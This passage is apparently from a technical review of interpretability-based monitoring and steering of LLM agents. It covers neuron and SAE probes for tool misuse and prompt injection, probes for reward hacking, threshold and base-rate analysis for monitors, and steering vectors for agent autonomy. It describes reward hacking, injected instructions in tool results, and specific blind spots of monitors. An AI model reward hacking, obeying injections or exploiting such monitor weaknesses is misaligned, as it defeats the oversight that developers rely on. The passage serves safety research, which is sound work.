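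Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, chose the position based on the mistake they wanted to detect. They studied six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A model can call a tool when no available tool suits the request (over-calling), fail to call a tool it needs (missing), or call a suitable tool with the wrong arguments (validity). The first two can be predicted before the model writes anything, but wrong arguments exist only once the model has written them.

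| Mistake | Position | AUROC across the six models | Neurons in the smallest good detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-calling | last token of the prompt | 0.908–0.996 | 2–16 |
| Missing | last token of the prompt | 0.895–1.000 | 1–2 |
| Validity | average over the generated call | 0.856–0.895 | about 128 |

The best position changes when a model reasons before it acts. When Qwen3 models used their optional mode of writing out their reasoning first, the probes for over-calling and missing generally did better at the last token of the reasoning than at the end of the prompt. Ke and colleagues measured this by average precision. This measure ranks the examples by score, takes the share of true cases among the examples down to each true case, and averages these shares. For over-calling on Qwen3-4B, average precision rose from 0.083 to 0.676, and for missing it rose from 0.831 to 0.948. They conclude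 that the decision to over-call forms during the reasoning.

The evidence for over-calling is weaker than it appears. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B over-called in only 0.7% of cases, and the usual test set has 177 prompts. The reported average precision of 0.676 and AUROC of 0.789 would both fit a test with three failures, two ranked at the top and one below about a hundred correct prompts. Average precision improved in all four Qwen3 models, but AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.743 in the 8B model. For agents that reason before every action, the end of the prompt may be too early to read the probe. However, adding Yap's vectors only during decode had no effect, which would be consistent with an earlier decision. Recording both the end of the prompt and a later position, then comparing them, takes little extra effort.

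### Detection with a few neurons

These detectors use neurons in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, so they need no SAE. Each neuron computes a number and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. Ke and colleagues kept the 3% of neurons that added most to the stream on failed runs and the 3% that added most on correct runs, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. On Qwen3-4B, this gave an AUROC of 0.994 for over-calling, compared with 0.978 for an existing linear probe on the raw residual stream.

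Random sets of neurons, matched to the chosen set in size and layers, detected the mistakes almost as well, with a difference in AUROC of at most 0.011. When the researchers changed only the random seed of the fitting software, just 12% of the top 100 neurons for over-calling stayed the same. Many neurons seem to carry the same information, so a short list of them can detect mistakes with little computation but doesn't explain them well.

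Ke and colleagues' labels come closer to capturing a disposition than Yap's do. They ran each prompt eight times and kept only the prompts on which the model always or never made the mistake, so a positive label marks a stable tendency of the model, at least on that prompt. This rule also removes the prompts that are hardest to classify (22 of the 177 for over-calling on Qwen3-4B), which probably raises the scores.

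The probe may also be detecting whether the prompt lists a tool. Qwen3-4B over-called in 53% of cases when the prompt listed no tool, but in only 1% when it listed an unsuitable one. A probe that detected only whether a tool was listed would have an AUROC of roughly 0.85 on this test set. The actual detector scored much higher, so this difference between prompts can't explain the whole result.

Ke and colleagues then used the detectors for steering, adding a correcting vector to the MLP outputs only when a detector predicted a mistake. They derived the vectors from average differences between correct and failed runs. Averaged over the six models, over-calling fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and the rate of correct calls on prompts that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Steering the neurons with the largest probe weights had no effect distinguishable from the controls.

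### Training on finished text, monitoring live text

Labelled examples are usually finished texts, but a monitor has to work while the agent is still writing. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, tested whether a detector trained on finished texts also works during generation. There is good reason to expect it to, because a language model's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Apart from rounding, the model therefore computes the same activation whether it reads a token or has just generated it. The main risk is that the model's own writing differs from the training text.

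The detectors had to assign one of seven business topics, such as legal, financial or healthcare, to every token. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 10,000 synthetic exchanges, most of them covering several topics, and marked where each topic began and ended. Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters processed these exchanges in prefill, and published SAEs encoded the activations of the last ten layers. The detectors were small neural networks of three designs, and most versions used a fixed set of 150 latents per layer. Unlike a linear probe on a single token, these networks can combine the latents at the current token with those at earlier tokens.

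When the researchers chose latents by how well the latents separated the topics, the average F1 across topics was 95–97% on held-out synthetic text. The researchers then had the Gemma models answer 1,000 test prompts. These answers had no labels, so the researchers measured the share of tokens that the detectors assigned to a topic the prompt had asked about. With good choices of latents, this share was 90–98%.

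The choice of latents mattered more on live text than on synthetic text. For one of the detectors on the 4B model, taking the latents with the largest total activation, without using the topic labels, reduced the share of requested topics to 69%. This was 25 points worse on Gemma's answers than a detector that used each token's own strongest latents, compared with a gap of only 5 points in F1 on synthetic text. A test on finished transcripts can therefore miss a weakness that appears in deployment.

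A detector could also score well by copying topics from the prompt. To check this, Mallagundla and Patel deleted one topic from the synthetic answers but left the question about it in the prompt. The detectors assigned the deleted topic to an average of only 1–4% of tokens, so they seem to respond mainly to the answer's text. No one has yet tested whether they place topic changes correctly in live text.

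As in the comparisons on short texts, the SAE did not improve accuracy, but it made the detectors smaller. On the 4B model, detectors using a fixed set of latents had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, while those using raw activations had 7.6 to 20.7 million.

The result supports applying a probe trained on prefill to tokens that the model generates, but it is only partly reassuring for traits. A topic is evident in nearly every sentence, while an inclination to skip asking for permission may not show in the text until the agent acts. The source of the training text also matters more for traits than for topics. GPT-5.6 Luna can write a paragraph about invoices that is as useful for training as Gemma's own. But its transcripts of bold behaviour would have the same weakness as the function-calling transcripts that Tatsat and Shater used, because the monitored model did not take the actions in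 them.

### Pooling scores over a run

The simplest way to summarise a turn (one message from the user or the agent) is to average the scores of its tokens. For a linear probe on raw activations, this equals the score of the average activation x̄:

(1/T) Σₜ (w · xₜ + b) = w · x̄ + b

When a linear probe reads activations directly, its average score over a turn equals its score on the average activation, so a monitor needs to store only one vector per turn to compute it. With an SAE, encoding every token and averaging the latents gives a different result from averaging the activations and encoding once, because a nonlinearity such as ReLU or TopK comes between the activation and the probe.

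*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses the second order. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained an SAE on the average activations of each of about 1.58 million chat turns. It has 32,768 latents, with about 128 active for a whole turn. An ordinary SAE with the same setting has about 128 active at every token, so a 1,000-token turn can have up to 128,000 activations to inspect.

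Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example in which the assistant claims that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). The strongest ordinary latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent was related to wrong answers in number puzzles. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two sets as complete descriptions of a turn, it preferred the turn-averaged latents 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using turn-averaged latents, compared with 95% using ordinary latents, which often reveal specific words. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

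Averaging a probe's scores over turns, and preferably over many runs, is a sensible way to measure a disposition, such as a tendency to act without asking permission. A single run can mislead because an agent with that tendency may get a task in which nothing needs permission, and a normally careful agent may fail to ask once. Averaging can also hide a single harmful act, since a 20-token command that deletes a database makes up only 1% of the average over a 2,000-token turn. The highest score in the run, or the score just before each tool call, is more useful for detecting acts.

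Taking the highest score in a run makes false alarms more likely as the run gets longer. If each harmless token independently had a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless run of 10,000 tokens would raise an alarm with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Checking only before tool calls helps, but 40 independent checks with a 1% false-alarm rate each would still flag 33% of harmless runs. Scores within a run are correlated, so the real rates would be lower, but a threshold chosen on short prompts will usually be too low for long runs.

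A better method is to choose the threshold using whole runs. The experimenter records the highest score in each of 1,000 harmless runs and sets the threshold so that ten of these scores exceed it. About 1% of harmless runs will then trigger a false alarm, as long as future runs are similar in length and content.

A monitor can also require more evidence than one high score before it raises an alarm. Mallagundla and Patel describe a text monitor that stops a response once it has flagged enough tokens and another that decides only at the ends of sentences. Both rules reduce the influence of a single noisy token, but they delay the alarm. If an action can't be undone, the alarm has to come before the tool call runs, so the monitor can wait only until the agent has finished writing the call.

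### Latents that carry information forward

An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately. If an agent reads something suspicious and acts on it 300 tokens later, the latents at the later token reveal this only if the model's activation still does. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each latent a memory. Its state s at token t mixes its previous state with its new activation a:

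sₜ = ρ sₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) aₜ

The decoder reconstructs the residual stream from these states. Training sets a separate persistence ρ, between 0 and 0.999, for each latent. Latents that help reconstruct later activations get a high ρ, without anyone having to choose them in advance. The table shows how much of a state remains if the latent doesn't activate again.

| Persistence ρ | After 10 tokens | After 50 tokens | After 350 tokens |
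|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.918 | 43% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 3.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 70% |

Most latents were fast and responded to specific strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No." in patent citations. The slowest 1% tended to follow broad subjects, such as cosmology or ethnic conflict, and their states indicated the current subject of a text almost as well as those of latents chosen using subject labels.

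Luo and colleagues tested the method on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in an email, web page or other tool result. They took runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, and labelled those with an injection positive and the rest negative. They kept only injections that had failed, because a successful attack usually ends in an obvious act, such as a money transfer, that would reveal the label. They fitted a linear probe at the last token of the untrusted text and applied it, without retraining, up to 350 tokens later.

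At the end of the injected text, fast latents and ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signal. Further on, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow latents kept a clearer signal. Stored memory alone probably can't explain this. Among the published examples for the model Luo and colleagues used, the highest ρ is 0.918, which leaves practically none of the stored memory after 350 tokens. They suggest that the same slow latents become active again later because the model's activations still reflect the injection. The later text could contribute too, for example if the agent remarks on the strange instructions.

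A monitor can also keep a record of an injection without slow latents by storing the highest score so far. A strong signal at the injected text would then still count 350 tokens later. Luo and colleagues compared representations at single positions and did not include such a running maximum in this test. A running maximum would be the natural baseline for anyone who wants to use persistent latents in practice.

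The agent in this test ran on Llama-3.3-70B, and a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, read the transcripts afterwards. The probes measured what Gemma represented about the text, not the agent's own activations. Adding a vector built from the slow latents made Gemma more likely to answer that the run should be flagged, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this result also concerns only the monitor, Gemma. A separate monitor works with agents whose activations are unavailable, but it can't detect reasoning that the agent never writes down, which is the main reason Lindsey gives for wanting to inspect activations.

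### Probes for reward hacking

*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes probes that read the agent's own activations. Reward hacking means getting the reward for a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire examined Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of rollouts. Its examples include copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests, so the term covers much more than sabotage.

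The signal Goodfire found is a direction in the space of raw activations, not a set of SAE latents. It is a mean difference computed from activations on simple synthetic code examples. To learn what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activate it most strongly. One is about computers designed to do well on a speed test instead of being fast, and another is about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. These texts are better evidence of what the direction represents than the score on the training examples, because they share a theme but not a format. However, a direction that responds to texts about cheating might also activate and cause a false alarm when an honest agent reviews someone else's code for cheating.

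According to Goodfire, the probes catch hacks that language models reading the agent's written reasoning miss, and they generalise well beyond their training data. If this holds up, it is encouraging for trait probes, because these probes moved from short synthetic code to long agent runs, and Yap's probes have yet to take that kind of step. A developer also needs to know how often the probes flag honest runs, which is hard to measure on benchmarks where most runs are hacks. If 96% of 1,000 rollouts are hacks, only 40 are honest, and even a probe that flagged none of those 40 could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

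### How many alarms are true

The false-alarm rate matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 0.5% of an agent's runs contain the behaviour, and the monitor detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 runs, 500 contain the behaviour and the monitor detects 450 of them. It also flags 995 of the 99,500 runs without it. So only 450 of the 1,445 alarms, or 31%, are correct.

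The table shows the share of true alarms for other base rates, still with 90% detection.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 31% | 82% |
| 0.05% | 4% | 31% |

A monitor that performs very well on a balanced test set can therefore be almost useless in deployment. AUROC doesn't reveal this, because it does not depend on the base rate. The example even assumes a very good probe, since detecting 90% of cases with 1% false alarms takes an AUROC of about 0.995 if the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. Under the same assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.945, the value implied for Yap's persistence probe, would detect only 47% of cases at that false-alarm rate.

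The number of transcripts adds to the problem. Goodfire mentions that Anthropic's investigation of its recent cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. If nearly all of them were harmless, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 4.8 million, far too many for people to read.

One solution is to use the probe, which takes little compute, as a first filter and have a slower monitor check the runs it flags. Constitutional Classifiers++, a safeguard against misuse that Mallagundla and Patel cite, combines a probe with a larger classifier in this way. Suppose the second monitor confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. Of the 1,445 flagged runs, it would confirm 405 true cases and about 50 false ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be true. The share of all true cases detected would fall from 90% to 81%. The gain would be smaller if both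 monitors made the same mistakes. A second monitor that reads only the transcript might also dismiss the cases the probe is meant to catch, in which the agent's text looks harmless.

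## Turning probe weights into a steering vector

A monitor reads the agent's activations without changing them. To change behaviour, Yap needed a vector of 2,048 numbers in the residual stream, but the probes have 16,384 weights, one per latent. Yap converted the weights into a residual-stream vector with a single matrix product, using the SAE's decoder. The resulting vector can point well away from the direction in which HIGH and LOW prompts differ.

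### The decoder projection

The decoder turns a code z into the reconstruction x̂ = W_decᵀz + b. Suppose an experimenter changes every latent by α times its probe weight, so that z becomes z + αw. The reconstruction then changes by

W_decᵀ(z + αw) + b − (W_decᵀz + b) = αW_decᵀw

Both z and b cancel, so the change is the same at every token. Yap defined the steering vector as this change for α = 1 and added it to the stream at the probe's layer:

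v = W_decᵀw

x′ = x + αv

The vector v is the sum of the latents' decoder rows, each multiplied by its latent's probe weight. A latent with a weight of −0.2, for example, contributes a fifth of its decoder row with the sign reversed. As a result, v pushes the stream against the decoder rows of negatively weighted latents even at tokens where those latents are already at zero, the lowest value the ReLU allows. The SAE has no code for the resulting state, and the model may rarely enter it on its own.

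### Why not edit the latents?

Yap argues against steering by changing the SAE latents themselves, as many experimenters do, because TopK sets every latent outside the top k to zero. Amplifying a zeroed latent has no effect, and changes to the active latents are limited to k directions at a time.

The example from the introduction shows when this is a problem. The encoder's dot products were 0.3, 2.1, −0.8 and 1.4, so with k = 2 the code was (0, 2.1, 0, 1.4). Suppose the probe gives latent 1 a weight of 0.5 and every other latent a weight of zero.

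| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply latent 1 by any number | It stays at 0 |
| Add 2 × 0.5 before TopK | It reaches 1.3, less than 1.4, so TopK still sets it to 0 |
| Add 2.4 × 0.5 before TopK | It jumps from 0 to 1.5, and latent 4 drops from 1.4 to 0 |
| Add 2 × 0.5 after TopK | It becomes 1, and the other latents keep their values |

Yap's objection applies to the first three edits but not to the last. Adding αw after TopK, decoding the result and adding back the SAE's reconstruction error gives x + αW_decᵀw, which is exactly Yap's intervention. The decoder projection therefore makes the same edit without running the SAE alongside the agent.

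### Three directions from one probe

The weights of a probe on raw activations give both the direction the probe measures and the direction an experimenter would add to steer the model. For a probe on SAE latents, these two directions can differ because the SAE's encoder and decoder directions can differ.

It follows from the encoder equation that a small change in x changes each active latent by the dot product of its encoder row with that change, and leaves inactive latents at zero, as long as the set of active latents stays the same. The probe's score therefore rises fastest along W_encᵀ(m ⊙ w), where m is a list with 1 for every active latent and 0 for the others, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication.

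This direction differs from token to token because m does. Only 64 latents are active at each token in the middle layers, so most of the latents with large weights may be inactive at a given token. The decoded weights v include all of these latents at every token, whether or not they are active.

A third candidate is the SAE's decoded mean difference. Let Δμ be the average code on HIGH prompts minus the average code on LOW prompts. Decoding it gives W_decᵀΔμ, the difference between the average reconstructions. This differs from the mean difference of the raw activations only by the difference between the two classes' average reconstruction errors.

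The two overlapping latents from the introduction have decoder rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the first latent's encoder direction is (1, −0.75). Suppose both latents are active, the probe weights are (1, 0), and the mean latent activations differ between the classes by Δμ = (1, 0.5).

| Direction | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which the score rises fastest | W_encᵀ(m ⊙ w) | (1, −0.75) |
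| Decoded weights | W_decᵀw | (1, 0) |
| Decoded mean difference | W_decᵀΔμ | (1.3, 0.4) |

The decoded weights lie 37° from the direction the probe reads and 17° from the decoded mean difference. An experimenter who only wanted a higher probe score would add (1, −0.75), but that could raise the score without changing behaviour.

### Filters and patterns

In the example, the second latent differs between the classes but has no weight. A classifier can also give a large weight to an input that contains none of the signal, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. This reverse case matters more for steering.

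They were writing for brain researchers, who often fit classifiers to recordings from many channels and interpret the weights as a map of the relevant brain activity. Their simplest example has two channels. Channel 1 records a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Channel 2 gets a weight as large in magnitude as channel 1's because it cancels the heartbeat.

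Haufe and colleagues call such weights a filter, and they call the strength of the signal in each channel a pattern, which is (1, 0) here. The filter differs even more from the pattern in another of their examples, where two classes differ by 3 units in channel 1 and not at all in channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. The resulting score has a correlation of 0.92 with the class labels, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone.

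A probe has to filter out noise to read a signal. Steering writes to the stream, where there is no noise to cancel, so the weights that did the filtering become an extra push. For example, in the section on building probes, latent A responded to both boldness and code, latent B responded only to code, and A − B identified boldness perfectly. Adding the decoded weights would push the stream along A's decoder row and against B's. An agent steered this way might become bolder but also less inclined to write code, even though the HIGH and LOW prompts contained equal amounts of code.

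Haufe and colleagues derive a formula that converts filters into patterns. For a single probe, it is

a = Σₓw / var(score)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which contains each input's variance and the covariance of each pair. Each entry of a is the covariance between one input and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score.

They tested the formula on artificial recordings from 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. The table gives the correlation of each estimate with the true pattern.

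| Estimate | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights without a penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights with an L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights with an L2 penalty, as in ridge | 0.76 |
| Patterns computed from any of these weights | 0.96–0.99 |

The penalties helped, but the weights were still large in a corner of the recording that contained only the distractor. Haufe and colleagues conclude that regularisation does not make a filter interpretable. A sparse filter can extract a signal that is present in many channels, so even a lasso probe with few latents may not show where the trait appears.

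For two classes and a probe without a penalty, the formula returns the mean difference, up to scale. Ridge gives nearly the same result unless the penalty is large. Anyone who wants the pattern of a trait can therefore skip the probe and calculate the mean difference. In the simulation, the covariance of each channel with the label did as well as the computed patterns. The correlation, which also divides by each channel's standard deviation, did worse (0.87) because it understated the channels with strong distractors. Yap's Trait Association Score divides by a standard deviation too, so it would have a similar drawback as a steering direction.

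### The penalty also sets the direction

A small example shows how the ridge penalty changes the steering vector. Two latents have perpendicular decoder rows of length 1, so decoding preserves angles. The class means differ only in the first latent, with Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both latents have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8.

For two classes, ridge weights are proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. The penalty is added to the variances on the diagonal but not to the covariance. Without a penalty, the weights must satisfy two equations:

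1·w₁ + 0.8·w₂ = 1

0.8·w₁ + 1·w₂ = 0

The second equation gives w₂ = −0.8w₁, so the weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). With λ = 1, the variances become 2, so the second equation becomes 0.8w₁ + 2w₂ = 0 and the weights are proportional to (1, −0.4). The last column of the table assumes normally distributed latents and enough data to estimate Σ accurately.

| λ added to the diagonal | Weights, up to scale | Cosine with the class difference | AUROC |
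|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 0.997 | 0.77 |
| no limit (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.76 |

In this example, the best detector is the vector furthest from the difference between the class means. An experimenter who chose λ for accuracy would pick a value near zero and get a steering vector that lowers the second latent by 0.8 for every unit it adds to the first. With few training examples, a larger λ might predict better, and it would also bring the vector closer to the difference between the means.

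The same applies to Yap's vectors, because the penalty λ, chosen for the best held-out R², also determined how far each vector lies from the mean difference. Two traits could therefore respond differently to steering partly because their probes had different penalties. This inference follows from the formula for ridge regression, and Yap did not study how λ affects steering.

It's hard to tell where Yap's vectors lie between the two extremes. The study lists the four penalties tried but not the one chosen for each trait. Yap also sums the squared errors over all n training examples, while Σ is an average, so the penalty adds λ/n to the diagonal. Even the largest penalty, 10, adds only 0.03 with 320 examples and 0.016 with 608. For latents with a variance of 1, as in the example, adding 0.03 would raise the cosine only from 0.78 to 0.79. If the variances were 0.001 and the covariance 0.0008,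 the same penalty would raise the cosine to almost exactly 1. Many SAE latents have small variances because they are rarely active, so a single penalty can leave some weights almost unchanged and bring others close to the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, use the same formula to construct a continuous range of directions in the raw residual stream. They express λ as a multiple of the average variance within the classes because that average differs greatly between models. It is about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it, so a λ of 1 would dominate the variances in LLaMA and hardly matter in Gemma. In nearly all their tests, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was.

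They also point out that with fewer examples than dimensions, as in Yap's regressions, shrinking λ towards zero moves the weights towards the part of Δμ along which training examples of the same class do not vary. The probe then gives every HIGH training prompt one score and every LOW training prompt another. Such a direction may reflect little more than which prompts the experimenter happened to write.

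Decoding can change the angles further, because the decoder rows of a real SAE aren't orthogonal. Yap's probes for risk calibration and tool-use eagerness share an SAE, and the cosine similarity between their weights was −0.017 before decoding and −0.065 after. This change is small, but decoding could change the angle between the weights and the mean difference by more. Yap did not measure that angle after decoding.

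The mean difference may not be the right steering direction either, because it includes everything that differs on average between the HIGH and LOW prompts. If a stock phrase occurs only in the HIGH prompts, the latents for that phrase enter the mean difference at full strength.

### How hard the vector pushes

A steering multiplier can't be interpreted without the length, or norm, of the vector it multiplies. Yap reports the norm for four of the five vectors.

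| Trait | Norm of v | Size of the push at α = 2 | Size of the push at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 10.58 | 21.2 | 31.7 |
| Risk calibration | 22.45 | 44.9 | 67.4 |
| Tool-use eagerness | 23.84 | 47.7 | 71.5 |
| Deference | 28.54 | 57.1 | 85.6 |

The autonomy vector steers less strongly at α = 3 than the deference vector does at α = 2, so comparing traits at the same multiplier means comparing them at different steering strengths.

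The lengths of the steering vectors depend partly on how the regression scales the probe weights. A probe has to turn the difference between the classes into a difference of about 1 between their scores. If a latent differs by 10 between the classes, a weight of 0.1 is enough, but if it differs by only 0.1, the weight has to be 10. Small class differences therefore tend to produce long steering vectors. The mean difference has a more natural scale, because α = 1 moves the average LOW activation to the average HIGH activation.

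Judging by the reported norms, even α = 1 seems to be a very large step on the probe's scale. If Yap didn't rescale the weights and the relevant decoder rows are roughly perpendicular, the autonomy weights w also have a norm of about 10.6. Adding w to the latents z would then raise w · z by the square of this norm, or about 112, while the labels for HIGH and LOW differ by 1. The steered activations would be far outside the range that the contrastive prompts produce.

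The effect of a push also depends on the size of the activation it is added to. Adding a vector of length 20 to an activation of length 200 is a moderate change, but adding it to one of length 10 nearly replaces the activation. Yap reports that the tool-use vector at α = 3 is 12.8 times the residual stream's RMS norm. That push has a length of 71.5, which implies an RMS norm of about 5.6.

However, Yap does not define "RMS norm", and the relative size of the push depends on its meaning. If it's the typical length of the activation vector, the push is 12.8 times as long as the activation. If it's the root mean square of the 2,048 coordinates, the activation's length is √2048 times larger, or about 253, and the push is 28% as long. The second reading seems more plausible because the steered agent still made tool calls in 74% of the scenarios. Anyone with the released vectors could check by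 measuring the activations at layer 21 on a few prompts.

A few tokens with massive activations can inflate an average length. If 999 tokens have activations of length 100 and one has an activation of length 10,000, the root mean square of the lengths is 332, more than three times the typical length. The median, preferably computed without the first token, is a safer reference.

Sadeghi and Becker avoid this problem by scaling the push to each token:

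h′ = h + a‖h‖w

Here w has length 1, so a = 0.1 always adds a vector one tenth as long as the activation h. Vectors of equal length can still disrupt a model to different degrees, so they also compare directions after adjusting the strengths until each intervention changes the model's next-word probabilities on neutral sentences by the same amount. A test of decoded weights against the mean difference would need a similar control, since the longer vector could otherwise seem more effective only because of its length.

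### Filtering before computing the direction

Yap fits the probe weights and then decodes them. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the SAE earlier, to change the activations before computing the direction from them.

One method starts with examples with and without a concept, such as sycophantic and honest answers, and encodes their last-token activations with the sparse autoencoder. It scores each latent by the difference between its class averages relative to its variance within the classes, and selects the k latents with the highest scores. It multiplies these latents by a factor m, between 10 and 100 for Llama-3.1-8B, and leaves the others unchanged. It then decodes the latents, adds back the reconstruction error, and calculates either a mean difference or the weights of a logistic regression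 on the resulting activations. This vector is already in the residual stream's space, so it needs no further conversion.

They call this denoising, but it amplifies the selected latents without removing anything. For the mean difference, the result is

new mean difference = old mean difference + (m − 1) × decoded mean difference of the selected latents

Suppose the old mean difference is (1, 2), where the 1 comes from a selected latent and the 2 is noise. With m = 10, the new mean difference is (10, 2), and its cosine with the selected latent's direction rises from 0.45 to 0.98.

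The effect on a penalised probe is less predictable, because multiplying a latent by m also multiplies its variance by m². In the ridge formula, a single latent whose class difference and variance are both 1 before scaling has a weight proportional to m/(m² + λ). Raising m from 1 to 10 lowers this value from 0.5 to 0.1 when λ = 1, but raises it from 0.001 to 0.009 when λ = 1,000. The penalty therefore affects the direction here as well, though the numbers would differ for the logistic regression that Zhao and colleagues used.

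The test of each vector used 50 open-ended prompts per concept, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers. The table shows the percentage-point rise in the share of answers with the desired behaviour for Llama-3.1-8B. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept changes by users, and myopic reward means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

| Concept | Probe | Probe with SAE | Mean difference | Mean difference with SAE |
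|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
| Corrigibility | 6 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Myopic reward | 14 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Positive Amazon reviews | 18 | 22 | 38 | 44 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 12 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Positive tweets | −2 | 8 | −2 | 2 |
| Average | 9.7 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 25.7 |

The SAE step improved the result in every row. Zhao and colleagues describe the gains as 4 to 16 points, but the gain for corrigibility with the mean difference was only 2. There was almost no room for improvement in that case. The unsteered model already gave the desired answer to 34 of the 50 prompts, and the plain mean difference raised this to 48 and the SAE version to 49.

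The gains were smaller on Gemma-2-2B. Of the twelve comparisons, the SAE version did better in seven, equally well in four and worse in one. The averages rose from 6.7 to 10.3 points for the probe and from 9.0 to 10.0 for the mean difference.

With 50 prompts, one answer changes a result by 2 percentage points, and a success rate of 40% has a standard error of about 7 points. On Llama, Zhao and colleagues also tried 35 versions of each SAE vector (seven values of k and five of m), but tuned only the steering strength for the ordinary methods. They describe no separate set of prompts for choosing these settings, so if the table reports the best of the 35 versions, some of the gain is probably luck.

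Another experiment suggests that the choice of latents matters. When Zhao and colleagues amplified the latents they had not selected, success generally fell as the amplification factor increased. In some cases it stayed about the same, which they attribute partly to relevant information in those latents.

For Yap's method, the comparison between the columns is more relevant than the gain from the SAE. On Llama, the mean difference without an SAE did as well on average as the probe with one, and it beat the probe without one on four of the six concepts. Yap acknowledges that the study did not try steering with a mean difference, and that if it worked comparably well, the SAE's role would be limited to selecting and interpreting latents.

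## What steering did to agents in the five-trait experiment

Yap's experiment had no mean-difference baseline, so it can't show whether the SAE improved the steering vectors, but it does show how they affected a working agent. The agent, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B with five tools, attempted 50 scenarios in each of 36 conditions, for a total of 1,800 rollouts. The conditions seem to be one unsteered baseline and 35 combinations of a vector, a multiplier between 1 and 10, and a choice of which tokens to steer (all tokens, only prefill tokens, or only decode tokens).

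The autonomy vector clearly made the agent act more and ask less. The evidence for the other four vectors is weaker, and some of Yap's broader conclusions depend on how the study scored each run.

### How Yap scored a run

Yap computed a proxy for each of five traits (tool use, autonomy, deference, persistence and risk) from the number and type of an agent's tool calls. The tool-use proxy is the number of proactive calls, meaning every call except a question to the user. The autonomy and deference proxies both depend on whether the agent used the ask-user tool, so a run that scores high on one scores low on the other.

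The abstract describes an unsteered agent that asks the user for help "78% of the time", which is the share of its tool calls that were questions. The 50 baseline runs contained 67 tool calls, 52 of them questions and 15 web searches. The agent called no tool in 19 runs. The published effect sizes imply that it asked a question in 23 of the 50 runs, or 46%, as shown below.

None of the proxies measures whether the agent completed its task. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on a similar decision, in which an agent must call a tool, ask for missing information or abstain because no tool is suitable. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method got slightly more of these decisions right than prompting did (42.0% against 40.5%), but it did worse on the follow-up (16.25% against 24.5%). An agent that scores as more autonomous on Yap's proxies could likewise be doing worse work.

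### The best result for each trait

The table gives the largest published effect on proactive calls for three of the vectors.

| Vector | Condition | Proactive calls per run | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 0.30 | – |
| Autonomy | every token, α = 3 | 1.92 | 1.04 |
| Deference | prefill only, α = 2 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| Tool-use eagerness | every token, α = 2 | 1.48 | 0.63 |

Yap's main result for autonomy is the almost identical d of 1.01 at α = 2 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43). For tool use, Yap emphasises α = 3, which produced far more calls but a d of only 0.39. At α = 2 on every token, the vectors for risk calibration and persistence had effects of only 0.26 and 0.25. Yap reports a p-value of 0.056 for persistence and doesn't count that result as a success.

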